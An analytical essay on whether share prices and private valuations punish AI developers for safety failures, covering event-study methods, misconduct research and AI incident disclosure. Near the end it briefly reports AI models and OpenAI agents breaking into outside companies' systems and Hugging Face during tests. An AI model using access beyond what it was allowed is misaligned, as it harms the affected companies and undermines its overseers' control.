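Investors react strongly after a disaster. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American chemical company that was the plant's majority owner, lost about $1 billion, more than a quarter of its market value, over the next week or so. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The American-listed shares of BP, which owned most of the well, fell from about $60 to about $27 by late June, a loss of roughly 55%, or more than $100 billion in market value.

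Most of the victims in both cases were strangers to the company. Research on ordinary misconduct finds little reputational damage when it hurts strangers, but here shareholders faced large legal and clean-up bills. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, and by 2018 BP put its total cost before tax at about $65 billion. Each company's market value initially fell by more than its bill, perhaps because investors at first feared something worse.

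Those falls do not show whether investors had priced the danger beforehand. If they had given BP a 1% chance of an accident that would cost shareholders $105 billion, the correct discount would have been about $1 billion, or roughly half a percent of the company's value. When the accident happened, the shares would still have crashed almost as far as if investors had ignored the risk.

The comparison works best for contained AI accidents. If a developer's model disabled a hospital network and caused $50 billion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion could pay. Its shareholders would bear the cost, so they would have good reason to value promises that prevented such an accident, as long as courts could trace the damage to the developer. That may be harder than tracing oil to a well, especially if a criminal had used the model. The comparison fails for damage far beyond the company's value,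 because Union Carbide and BP could pay all they owed, so limited liability did not protect their shareholders.

### Liability insurance

Insurance could put a price on the part of the damage that shareholders would not otherwise bear. If the developer in the first example had to insure against the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion at a 1% chance of catastrophe and $50 billion at 0.5%. The $20 billion safety programme would save $50 billion in premiums, so shareholders would want it too.

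The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily. Shavell illustrates why with a person who has $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of that person's premium for full cover would go towards losses they could never have paid themselves. A law could make the cover compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this tends to improve safety only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise, customers may take less care because the insurer will pay for the harm. An insurer can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but would find it much harder to judge whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

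Insurers may also be unable to provide the cover. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insured losses from natural disasters worldwide have recently been somewhat more than $100 billion a year, about a hundredth of the damage in the example. A smaller policy would not make shareholders take account of the harm to everybody else. They already stand to lose the first $1 trillion, so a policy that paid only the first $100 billion would mostly move a cost they already bear to the insurer. The policy would have to cover damage beyond the company's own value, which insurers are least able to do.

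American nuclear law addresses a similar shortage. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at about that amount. This guarantees victims some money quickly, but in the very worst accidents operators would not bear the costs above the cap.

Disclosure to investors has the same gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus covers harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to other people, and argues that some of this harm will eventually affect shareholders. He says the prospectus leaves out cases such as a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud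 and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI. Neither case involved Anthropic's models, so an investor could reasonably object that they are weak evidence about the company's own liabilities.

A prospectus exists to inform people who are buying shares, so it covers only their losses. A diversified fund could still use a public statement to estimate the damage to its other holdings before voting. An investor who held shares only in the developer would have no financial reason to count harm beyond what the company could be made to pay for.

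## How share prices respond to news of corporate misconduct

Researchers have measured investors' reactions to misconduct at thousands of listed companies. Little of this work concerns AI, but it suggests how far a developer's valuation might fall if it broke a safety promise, and which promises investors would care about. Nearly all of it uses event studies, which compare a share's return around the time of a piece of news with the return it would probably have had without the news.

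### How an event study works

The researcher begins by measuring how the share normally moves, using a period of ordinary trading called the estimation window. Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, used 250 trading days that ended 50 days before each event. The gap stops rumours about the event from distorting the benchmark. Over this period the researcher fits a straight line, known as the market model, that relates the share's daily return to the return of the whole market. The abnormal return (AR) on any later day is the part that the line does not explain:

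AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's. β is the number of percentage points the share usually moves when the market moves by one, and α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window. The window usually starts shortly before the news comes out, in case it leaked, and ends shortly afterwards, in case some investors were slow to react.

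Suppose a company worth $100 billion has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2, and a newspaper reports that it hid a safety problem.

| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the report | +0.50% | +0.65% | +0.30% | −0.35% |
| Day of the report | −1.00% | −1.15% | −3.00% | −1.85% |
| Day after the report | +0.25% | +0.35% | +0.55% | +0.20% |

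The cumulative abnormal return is −2.00%, a loss of about $2 billion, but this might be chance. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, the standard deviation of its three-day total is about 3.5% (2% × √3). At the usual 5% significance level, only a three-day fall of more than about 6.8% would count as evidence that investors had reacted. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 6.8% fall is a loss of $68 billion.

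Researchers get around this by averaging over many events. Their test statistic is

t = average CAR / (s / √N)

where s is the standard deviation of the cumulative abnormal returns and N is the number of events. The bottom half of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. A t beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If 100 companies like the one in the example had an average cumulative abnormal return of −2%, t would be about −5.8. If the average were only −0.1%, the researcher would need about 4,600 events.

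A newly listed company poses a further problem because it does not have a year of past returns. Anthropic will not have 250 trading days of returns until about November 2027.

### The average cost of bad news

The largest studies use databases of news about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, which range from oil spills to accounting fraud. Krüger took his events from KLD, a company that rated firms' social conduct and whose analysts picked the stories they considered important, but he left out corporate governance. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) uses a much broader feed from RepRisk, a data company that scans more than 150,000 sources, including local news. *Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2026) covers only drug companies. It also describes a study by Capelle-Blancard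 and Petit (2019) that followed 100 of the world's largest companies. *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) separates news that is financially material in the company's industry from other news.

| Study | Companies | Period | News | Response to bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krüger | 745 American | 2001–2007 | 2,116 events, 1,542 of them negative | −0.88% over 11 days |
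| Capelle-Blancard and Petit | 100 very large | 2002–2010 | About 33,000 items | About −0.1% |
| Serafeim and Yoon | 3,109 in several countries | 2010–2018 | 109,014 company-days | None unless the news is financially material |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit | 2,309 American | 2007–2020 | 44,859 items | −0.08% over 3 days, −0.12% over 7 |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 116 American drug makers | 2007–2023 | 3,720 events | Falls both before and on the day of the news |

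Gantchev and co-authors (2022) also found that share prices fell after bad news about companies' environmental and social conduct. According to Muktadir-Al-Mukit, the study found that investors who care about these issues then sold their shares.

In most of these studies, share prices fell on average after news of misconduct, but the average fall in the larger samples was tiny. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit's data, the standard deviation of the three-day returns was 4.56%, more than fifty times the average fall, and in nearly half the cases the share did better than the market model predicted. He multiplies the average falls by the companies' average market value of about $75 billion to get losses of $60 million to $90 million. That probably overstates the typical loss, because shares in larger companies fell by a smaller percentage.

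Such a small fall in value would rarely deter a company with much to gain. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier, worth $500 billion, gained $6 billion by quietly dropping outside testing. A 0.12% fall would cost its shareholders $600 million, a tenth of that gain, and only if the breach became public.

Share prices fall further after some kinds of news than others. Muktadir-Al-Mukit found an average fall of 0.22% over seven days when an incident was both severe and reported by an influential source. News that appeared only in minor sources had no measurable effect. Prices fell 0.20% after financially material incidents, compared with 0.07% after others. Fraud had the largest effect of the 28 issues that RepRisk tracks, with a fall of 0.70%, while dangers to health or the environment from a company's products led to a fall of 0.27%. Even a 0.70% fall would reduce the hypothetical developer's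 value by only $3.5 billion.

### Why the studies disagree

The average fall Krüger found is about seven times Muktadir-Al-Mukit's, although their methods are similar. Krüger used a longer event window, but the choice of news probably matters more. His sample has fewer than three events per company over seven years, all of which KLD's analysts thought worth recording. Capelle-Blancard and Petit had about 330 news items per company over nine years, or one every ten days. News that frequent seldom surprises investors, and an event study detects only reactions to surprises. AI developers also attract frequent criticism, so their investors may respond more like those of the 100 giant companies in Capelle-Blancard and Petit's sample than like those in Krüger's.

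The studies also differ on good news. Krüger found no significant response to it over 11 days and a small fall of 0.47% over 21 days. Serafeim and Yoon found that investors respond more to good news than to bad. Citing a working-paper version of their study, LeCompte's *ESG News and Stock Returns* reports that share prices rose 0.60% on the day when at least three items of financially material good news appeared together. These findings may be compatible, because Krüger's good news included charitable giving, which costs shareholders money, whereas Serafeim and Yoon's result concerns issues that affect profits.

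Investors' response also depends on their earlier opinion of the company. Krüger found that they responded more favourably to good news when a company had a poor record to repair. A later study by Serafeim and Yoon, summarised by the asset manager Mirova, found that the gap between returns after good news and returns after bad news was about 0.75 percentage points for companies with low ESG ratings and 0.34 for those with high ratings. When rating agencies disagreed about a company, investors hardly responded to either kind of news. A developer with a strong reputation for safety might gain little from keeping its promises, because investors already expect it to.

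Akyildirim and colleagues contradict Muktadir-Al-Mukit on several points. Among drug companies, they found that neither the severity of an incident nor the reach of the source affected returns, and that only environmental incidents had a significant cumulative effect. Share prices fell more after repeated incidents than after first offences, whereas Muktadir-Al-Mukit found slightly larger falls after first offences. Drug companies may be different, but the sample is also too small to settle the question of severity. If its returns vary as much as those in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's sample, 3,720 events split evenly into severe and mild could reveal only a difference of at least about 0.3 percentage points.

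Muktadir-Al-Mukit's evidence on severity is not very strong. Shareholders' losses were larger after severe incidents than mild ones over three and five days, but over seven days they were 0.11% after severe incidents and 0.13% after mild ones. In his regressions, an incident's severity, reach and materiality, together with the company's size, debts and other characteristics, explained between 1% and 1.4% of the variation in returns, so knowing that an incident was severe would hardly help predict the share price.

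### Separating fines from lost reputation

A share can fall after misconduct even if nobody trusts the company any less, because investors expect fines, lawsuits and clean-up costs. To isolate the loss of reputation, researchers subtract everything else they can measure:

reputational loss = fall in market value − expected legal penalties − correction of false accounts

When a company is revealed to have exaggerated its profits, its share price falls to where honest accounts would have put it. This correction happens regardless of what customers and lenders think of the deception.

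Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to all 585 companies that US federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. Of the $380 million that a $1 billion company would lose, about $93 million corrected the inflated share price, $33 million reflected legal penalties, and the remaining $253 million or so came from damage to reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, and it was larger at companies that depended more on trust because they made promises that no written contract covered.

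Any error in the subtraction ends up in the reputational figure. If investors feared a bigger fine than the researchers assumed, for example, the difference counts as lost reputation. American cases also unfold over years, from the first rumour to the last lawsuit, so Karpoff and colleagues had to add up price falls on many dates. Some of those falls may have had other causes.

Armour and colleagues avoided most of these problems by studying Britain, where regulators used to announce nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. From 83 cases at listed companies between 2001 and 2011, they removed 28 in which the story had come out early and 15 with other complications, such as unrelated news on the same day, which left 40. On average, the shares fell by 1.68% over three days, and lost reputation cost the companies almost nine times as much as the fines.

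All of that loss came from the 26 cases in which the company harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable products. Shares in those cases fell by 2.62%. In the other 14 cases, which included lax controls on money laundering, the victims were third parties who did not deal with the company. Shares in those cases rose by 0.24%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found mistreated customers. With only 14 cases, however, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a real loss of nearly 2% remains possible.

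Research on pollution supports the same conclusion with a larger sample. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value after breaking environmental rules, but only by roughly the amount of the legal penalties. Mirova's summary of the paper reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and an average share price fall of 1.69% after the first press report. Brady and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original data and then with newer data. They also found no significant reputational loss, and share prices fell by less in the newer data.

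Krüger's results seem to point the other way. In his sample, the largest falls followed news about harm to local communities (2.14%) and to the environment (1.54%). But investors may have been reacting to the fines and clean-up costs they expected. Krüger did not subtract these from the fall in value, and he found stronger reactions to news with more legal and economic content.

### What this implies for promises that protect the public

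A promise to test for biological-weapons risks mainly protects people who do no business with the developer, as a pollution limit does. If investors treat a broken promise of this kind as they treat pollution, the total value of the developer's shares should fall by about the legal penalty they expect. That penalty is currently very small unless somebody gets hurt. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published safety frameworks, which is 0.0001% of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

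In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers and investors. A fine may be the only loss shareholders suffer when a company harms third parties, whereas cheating customers lowers the company's share price even without a fine.

The same breach would cost the developer more if it falsely told business customers or shareholders that it had run the tests. Investors punish companies most heavily for misleading people they deal with, and the misled shareholders might also sue. If the developer instead announces that it will no longer run the tests, the research gives little reason to expect a large fall in its share price.

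Even a developer that lied about a safety test would probably lose less than 38% of its value. Investors use a company's accounts to estimate what its shares are worth, so false accounts make those estimates unreliable. A lie about a safety test might make investors doubt management, but it would not change last year's revenue.

### Why some measured losses disappear

Most earlier event studies found that cyberattacks lower the share prices of the companies they hit. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) tested this using news headlines from 2012 to 2022. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), used share returns for 119 companies. The average abnormal return was −0.89%, a total loss of $277 billion. This result was significant well beyond the 1% level by the standard test, but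 was no longer significant after corrections for two biases.

Share prices become more volatile around news, which can make a price reaction seem more statistically significant than it is. If the standard deviation of a share's daily return is 2% on ordinary days but 3% around an incident, a test that assumes 2% will overstate the t-statistic by 50%.

The other bias arises because the companies' returns are related. The usual formula for t treats every event as a separate piece of evidence, but two banks hit in the same week may both fall for a reason that has nothing to do with the attacks. If the average correlation between the events is ρ, the correct standard error is

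(s / √N) × √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 100 companies have an average cumulative abnormal return of −0.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.5%. The usual formula, which assumes that the companies' returns are independent, gives a t-statistic of about −2.6, which is statistically significant. If the abnormal returns of any two companies have a correlation of just 0.03, the standard error doubles and the t-statistic shrinks to about −1.3, which is no longer significant.

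Even after the corrections, cyberattacks may still lower share prices. The best estimate is still a loss of 0.89%, but the margin of error now includes zero. The losses were clearer for some groups of incidents. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%, or $1.2 billion. Maréchal and colleagues found no significant effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Because they tested many types of incident, industries and years, one or two groups could look significant by chance. The result for data breaches is still plausible, because a breach often exposes customers' information, and investors punish harm to customers in other settings.

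Related returns are a bigger problem when events cluster in time, as they do when a regulator acts against a whole industry or one scandal prompts journalists to look for others. Muktadir-Al-Mukit's sample contains about 13 news items for every trading day. He kept only the most severe item per company per week, which stops a single scandal from counting several times but doesn't correct for related returns across companies. If accounting for these doubled his standard error, the t-statistic for his three-day result would fall from −3.8 to −1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

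When news leaks before a company confirms it, a study that uses only the confirmation date tends to understate the loss. Suppose breaking a promise would reduce a company's value by 2%, and a rumour convinces investors that there is an even chance the company has broken it. The share price falls by 1% on the rumour and by another 1% when the company confirms it, so the study finds only half the loss. Akyildirim and colleagues found significant falls in drug companies' share prices before the recorded news date, which suggests that leaks are common. Armour and colleagues had excluded leaked cases, but their results showed the same pattern when they put 11 of them back and added the fall on the day each story first came out. This remedy needs a known date for the leak, which may not exist when an AI developer gradually withdraws money or computing power from its safety team.

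A longer event window captures more of the price change caused by leaked news, but also more unrelated price movement. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, its returns over 21 trading days have a standard deviation of about 9%, so a researcher needs about seven times as many events to detect the same loss as over three days. Researchers who try several windows may also be tempted to emphasise the one that gives the clearest result.

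Publication bias exaggerates losses, because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. In a study of 40 events where returns have a standard deviation of 3.5%, the average fall must be about 1.1% or more to be significant. If the true average fall were 0.3%, any such study that found a significant fall would report one more than three times too large, while studies with more accurate estimates might never be published.

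Akyildirim and colleagues cite a review of event studies on environmental harm in which the average fall in share price was about 2% but the median was only 0.6%. Publication bias could explain the gap, as could a few disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. In the largest general samples, the average fall was about 0.1%. These samples are less exposed to publication bias because they are large enough for very small effects to be detectable.

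## How share prices respond to AI failures and AI risk news

There is less research on AI incidents than on fraud or pollution, and it is newer. The most alarming figure comes from a very small sample of five American financial companies. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found that these companies had an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. If that were typical, an AI incident would cost shareholders more than half as much as the exposure of false accounts, and over twenty times as much as a cyberattack.

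Five companies are too few to support such a conclusion. One company that lost 90% and four that lost 3.8% each would produce the same average. Even if the losses were more evenly spread, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way, so the true average could be no loss at all. Some of the companies may also have been in trouble already. Durongkadej and colleagues found that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than those without, and shares in a weak company can fall steeply for many reasons. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which is close to the average fall after bad news of any kind in the largest samples.

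### Failures that cost a company business

Some AI failures have clearly moved share prices. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot showed it making a factual error about a space telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7% in a day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion. The error harmed nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google would lose search users to Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. In November 2021 the property website Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business because its algorithm could not predict house prices well enough. Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

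Investors also respond quickly when AI threatens other companies' businesses. In early February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic released a tool for routine legal work (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, 2026). Days later, a former maker of karaoke machines set off a fall in trucking shares by announcing that it had moved more freight without hiring more staff. Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026) cautions that such falls were fairly small and that nobody knows exactly why markets move. Still, investors who sell trucking shares over such an announcement are following AI news closely, so if they do not react to a broken safety promise, inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

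### Which AI harms companies tell investors about

American listed companies must describe their material risks in filings with the securities regulator. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to see which AI harms companies treat as financial risks. They matched 1,901 incidents from public databases to the filings of the companies that had built or used the AI systems. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing either.

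Disclosure varied widely by type of incident. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions, false answers and security flaws. They did so for fewer than half of discrimination and privacy incidents, and for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT's release. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it was still 96% since the start of 2024.

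Even companies that warn of a type of risk rarely tell investors when it materialises. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched companies' filings for the year after each of 307 incidents. The companies specifically mentioned only four incidents and reported a related legal consequence for three more. Disclosure tended to follow large costs or formal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-taxi business. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 minor ones, too few disclosures to show whether severity made a difference.

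This pattern resembles the British evidence on regulatory penalties, in which companies lost reputation only when they had harmed their own customers or investors. But it shows what companies consider material, and shareholders may disagree. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe what each incident cost, so they could not tell whether an undisclosed harm had cost the company nothing or a lot. Their categories also don't isolate catastrophic risk, because they group weapons with cyberattacks, which companies disclose fairly often.

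Share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk, according to research by Jiang and co-authors cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. Wang and Yen, in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found signs that investors value a company's disclosure of AI risks. A developer that warns of failures may therefore lose less when one happens, because its share price already allows for some of the damage.

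These studies leave out most recorded AI incidents. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected involved no company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC, was linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet.

### News that affected many companies at once

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studies investors' concern about AI risk by comparing companies' share returns after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made the risk more prominent for all of them. It sorts about 1,800 American companies, excluding technology firms, by their ESG ratings before the release. Over roughly the next two weeks, the lowest-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while the highest-rated fifth gained about 1%. The penalty for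 a low rating fell mainly on companies that used AI heavily or were well placed to do so, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts more for low-rated companies than for others, but the price of options that pay out if a share crashes rose more for the low-rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a data breach, a discrimination lawsuit or a similar accident. The result held after the kind of correction for related returns that removed the apparent effect of cyberattacks in the work of Maréchal and colleagues.

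The timing is less convincing, because ratings had no significant effect over the three days around the release and the gap opened only later. Investors may have needed time to grasp what ChatGPT could do, but unrelated news is also more likely to affect prices over a longer window.

Something other than a reward for bearing the risk must explain much of the later gain in low-rated companies' shares. From 2023 to 2024, low-rated companies with high AI exposure beat high-rated ones by about 55%, which Ceccarelli and Wang interpret as that reward. After adjustment for other influences, the difference was about 0.08% a day, or some 20% a year. If investors had required an extra 20% a year for two years, the shares should have fallen by about 30% at the start, but the initial fall was closer to 5%. Ceccarelli and Wang warn against relying on the exact size of the gain, because the comparison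 drew on only 211 companies and ignored trading costs.

They repeated the test for OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The lowest-rated fifth of companies did 0.81 percentage points worse than the middle fifth over a few days, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The link between ratings and returns was again stronger among companies with high AI exposure. These companies might use AI but do not develop frontier models, so the test shows at most that a scare at OpenAI made investors warier of its potential customers.

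Investors also seem to dislike rules intended to make AI safer. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025), Kris Shen ranked companies by how much their managers and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. Over the ten days after the order, shares in the companies that discussed it most returned 1.84 percentage points less than shares in those that discussed it least. The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies, which suggests investors expected the burden to fall mainly on them.

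If investors mark companies down when safety rules tighten, they might reward a developer that loosens its own. The reaction to one order is weak support for that idea, because the comparison covers the same ten days for every company, and anything else that moved AI shares in that period could have affected the result. President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 might have tested the opposite case, but within a week the success of a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had caused AI shares to fall sharply.

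### What it means for AI risk to be priced

Economists call a risk "priced" if shares that are more exposed to it earn a different return on average. Suppose investors expect two shares to be worth $110 each in a year. They want a 10% return on one, so they pay $100 for it. They want 12% on the other because it tends to do badly when AI risks worsen, so they pay about $98.

A risk can lower a share's value without being priced in this sense. If a $100 share has a 2% chance of losing $50 in a scandal, investors should pay about $1 less for it. But someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies can absorb one company's scandal, so they don't need a higher average return. Only a risk that affects many companies at once is likely to be priced.

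Yanhui Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) draws on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "risk" or "threat". A computer model grouped the articles' vocabulary into topics, which Shen matched to the seven categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers. Four categories had enough news for a daily index: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Each month, Shen sorted shares by how they had recently moved with unexpected changes in each index, then compared their returns the following month.

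Misinformation was the only AI risk for which a share's exposure was reliably linked to its returns. Shares that tended to rise on unexpected news about misinformation earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that tended to fall, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. A second method gave significant results in all 30 versions that Yanhui Shen tried, but these versions reuse much of the same data, so they provide less support than 30 separate tests would.

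The measure of exposure also seems unreliable, because the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups shrank by about 95% in the month after sorting. Most of the original difference was probably noise, so it is unclear how much the groups differed in their exposure to the news.

The misinformation label is also misleading, because the index is based on a single topic that mixes elections, politics and AI regulation. Its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Yanhui Shen suggests that a rise in the index signals clearer government policy. If so, investors want extra return from shares that do badly when policy is uncertain, which has little to do with false information.

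The study has no index for the category closest to frontier safety, which covers unreliable systems and severe failures. None of the topics resembled the category closely enough, even though the sample includes coverage of fears that AI could cause human extinction. The study therefore doesn't show whether share prices reflect this category of risk. Shen had expected it to matter little so far, because most technical failures still affect one system or company at a time.

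### Google and Meta

Google is a direct example of a listed developer weakening a safety commitment. In 2018 it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it published revised principles without the pledge. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced quarterly results the same day. Cloud revenue was disappointing, and Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion that year, far more than analysts had expected, mostly on data centres and other infrastructure. Its shares fell about 7% the next day.

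The results easily explain that fall, and an event study cannot separate two pieces of news that reach investors between one day's close and the next. The direction of any response to the dropped pledge is also unclear, because some investors may have worried about staff protests while others may have welcomed the chance of military contracts. Either response would probably have been small, since a new contract worth $1 billion a year would have added only about 0.3% to Alphabet's annual revenue of $350 billion.

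Alphabet's size also dilutes any loss at its AI lab, just as SpaceX's size dilutes any loss at xAI. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 2% a day for the parent's abnormal return, so a one-day fall would have to be at least about 3.9% to be statistically significant.

| Lab's share of the parent's value | Fall in the parent's shares if the lab loses 10% of its value | Loss at the lab needed for a significant fall |
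|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 100% (an independent lab) | 10% | 3.9% |

Research on cyberattacks shows a similar effect of company size. Block's *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* found that when companies disclosed a serious incident between 2023 and 2025, share prices tended to fall further at smaller companies.

Dilution also makes investors' response to more recent accidents less informative. Meta confirmed in August 2026, and Google in September, that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. If such a break-in eventually cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion in compensation and legal fees, its shares should fall by 0.05%, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. Investors may also have been less surprised by these cases because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform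 for sharing AI models, in July.

A break-in would matter more to shareholders if it led governments to restrict AI development. But restrictions would hurt other AI companies too, and event studies can miss losses that a whole industry shares because, as Johannesson and colleagues explain, the market or industry index used as the benchmark may also react to the news. Suppose a break-in makes investors expect stricter rules, so that Alphabet's shares fall by 3% and the index falls by 1%. If Alphabet normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the index, the study will treat 1.2 points of the fall as an ordinary market movement and attribute only 1.8 points to the break-in.

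Conversely, comparing a company's shares with an industry index can overstate its loss when rivals benefit. In July 2020 Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips, and its shares fell while those of its competitor AMD rose. An industry index that included AMD would have overstated Intel's loss. The same could happen to Alphabet if customers left Google for another listed AI company after an accident.

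## Measuring reputational loss when a company has no share price

OpenAI has no daily share price to use in an event study, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. Measuring what a safety controversy cost a private developer therefore requires a substitute, and most substitutes either update slowly or mix the developer's value with something else.

### Funding-round valuations

The post-money valuation is the most widely reported substitute for a share price. It values every share at the price of the newest ones, although new investors often receive rights that staff and earlier investors lack.

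*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) used legal filings to value each class of share at 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double the estimate. Of the companies, 15% had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return if the company went public, 24% had let them veto a listing at a low price, and 30% had promised to pay them before all other investors. Adjusting for such terms put 65 of the 135 companies below $1 billion.

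For example, the last private round of the payments company Square valued it at $6 billion, according to Lynch (2017), but investors in that round were promised extra compensation if the eventual listing disappointed them. The model valued Square at $2.2 billion, and the company went public in 2015 at $2.66 billion.

A guarantee of this kind can hide the cost of a controversy. Suppose a developer is selling a 10% stake for $10 billion, at a post-money valuation of $100 billion. Investors think the company has a 90% chance of eventually being worth $110 billion and a 10% chance of being worth only $10 billion. A safety controversy then doubles the chance of the bad outcome. The developer still wants to sell the stake at the old price, so it promises the new investors their $10 billion back before anyone else receives anything.

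| | No controversy, ordinary shares | Controversy, ordinary shares | Controversy, money-back guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bad outcome | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected value of the company | $100 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Expected value of the new 10% stake | $10 billion | $9 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Expected value of everyone else's shares | $90 billion | $81 billion | $79.2 billion |

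With the guarantee, new investors will pay $10 billion and newspapers will report an unchanged valuation of $100 billion, even though the company has lost 10% of its value and the stakes held by its staff and earlier investors have lost 12%.

Funding rounds can still measure changes in a company's value, even though they overstate it by 48% on average. If a company's last two rounds both overstated its value by 48%, the percentage change between them is still correct. The comparison fails when the terms change, which is most likely when a company is in trouble. In 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX raised money by promising to pay investors first, and twice what they put in, if the company was wound up. A developer with more offers than it needs has less reason to make such promises. Researchers can check some of the terms, because American companies file their charters with the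 state where they are registered, but side agreements usually stay private.

### Secondary sales and broker quotes

Secondary sales happen more often than funding rounds, but the prices in large ones can be just as out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI completed a tender offer in which staff sold about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in March, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation*. OpenAI had planned the sale since March, as 李 reported in *IPO前再套现*. The price therefore doesn't measure how investors reacted to the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

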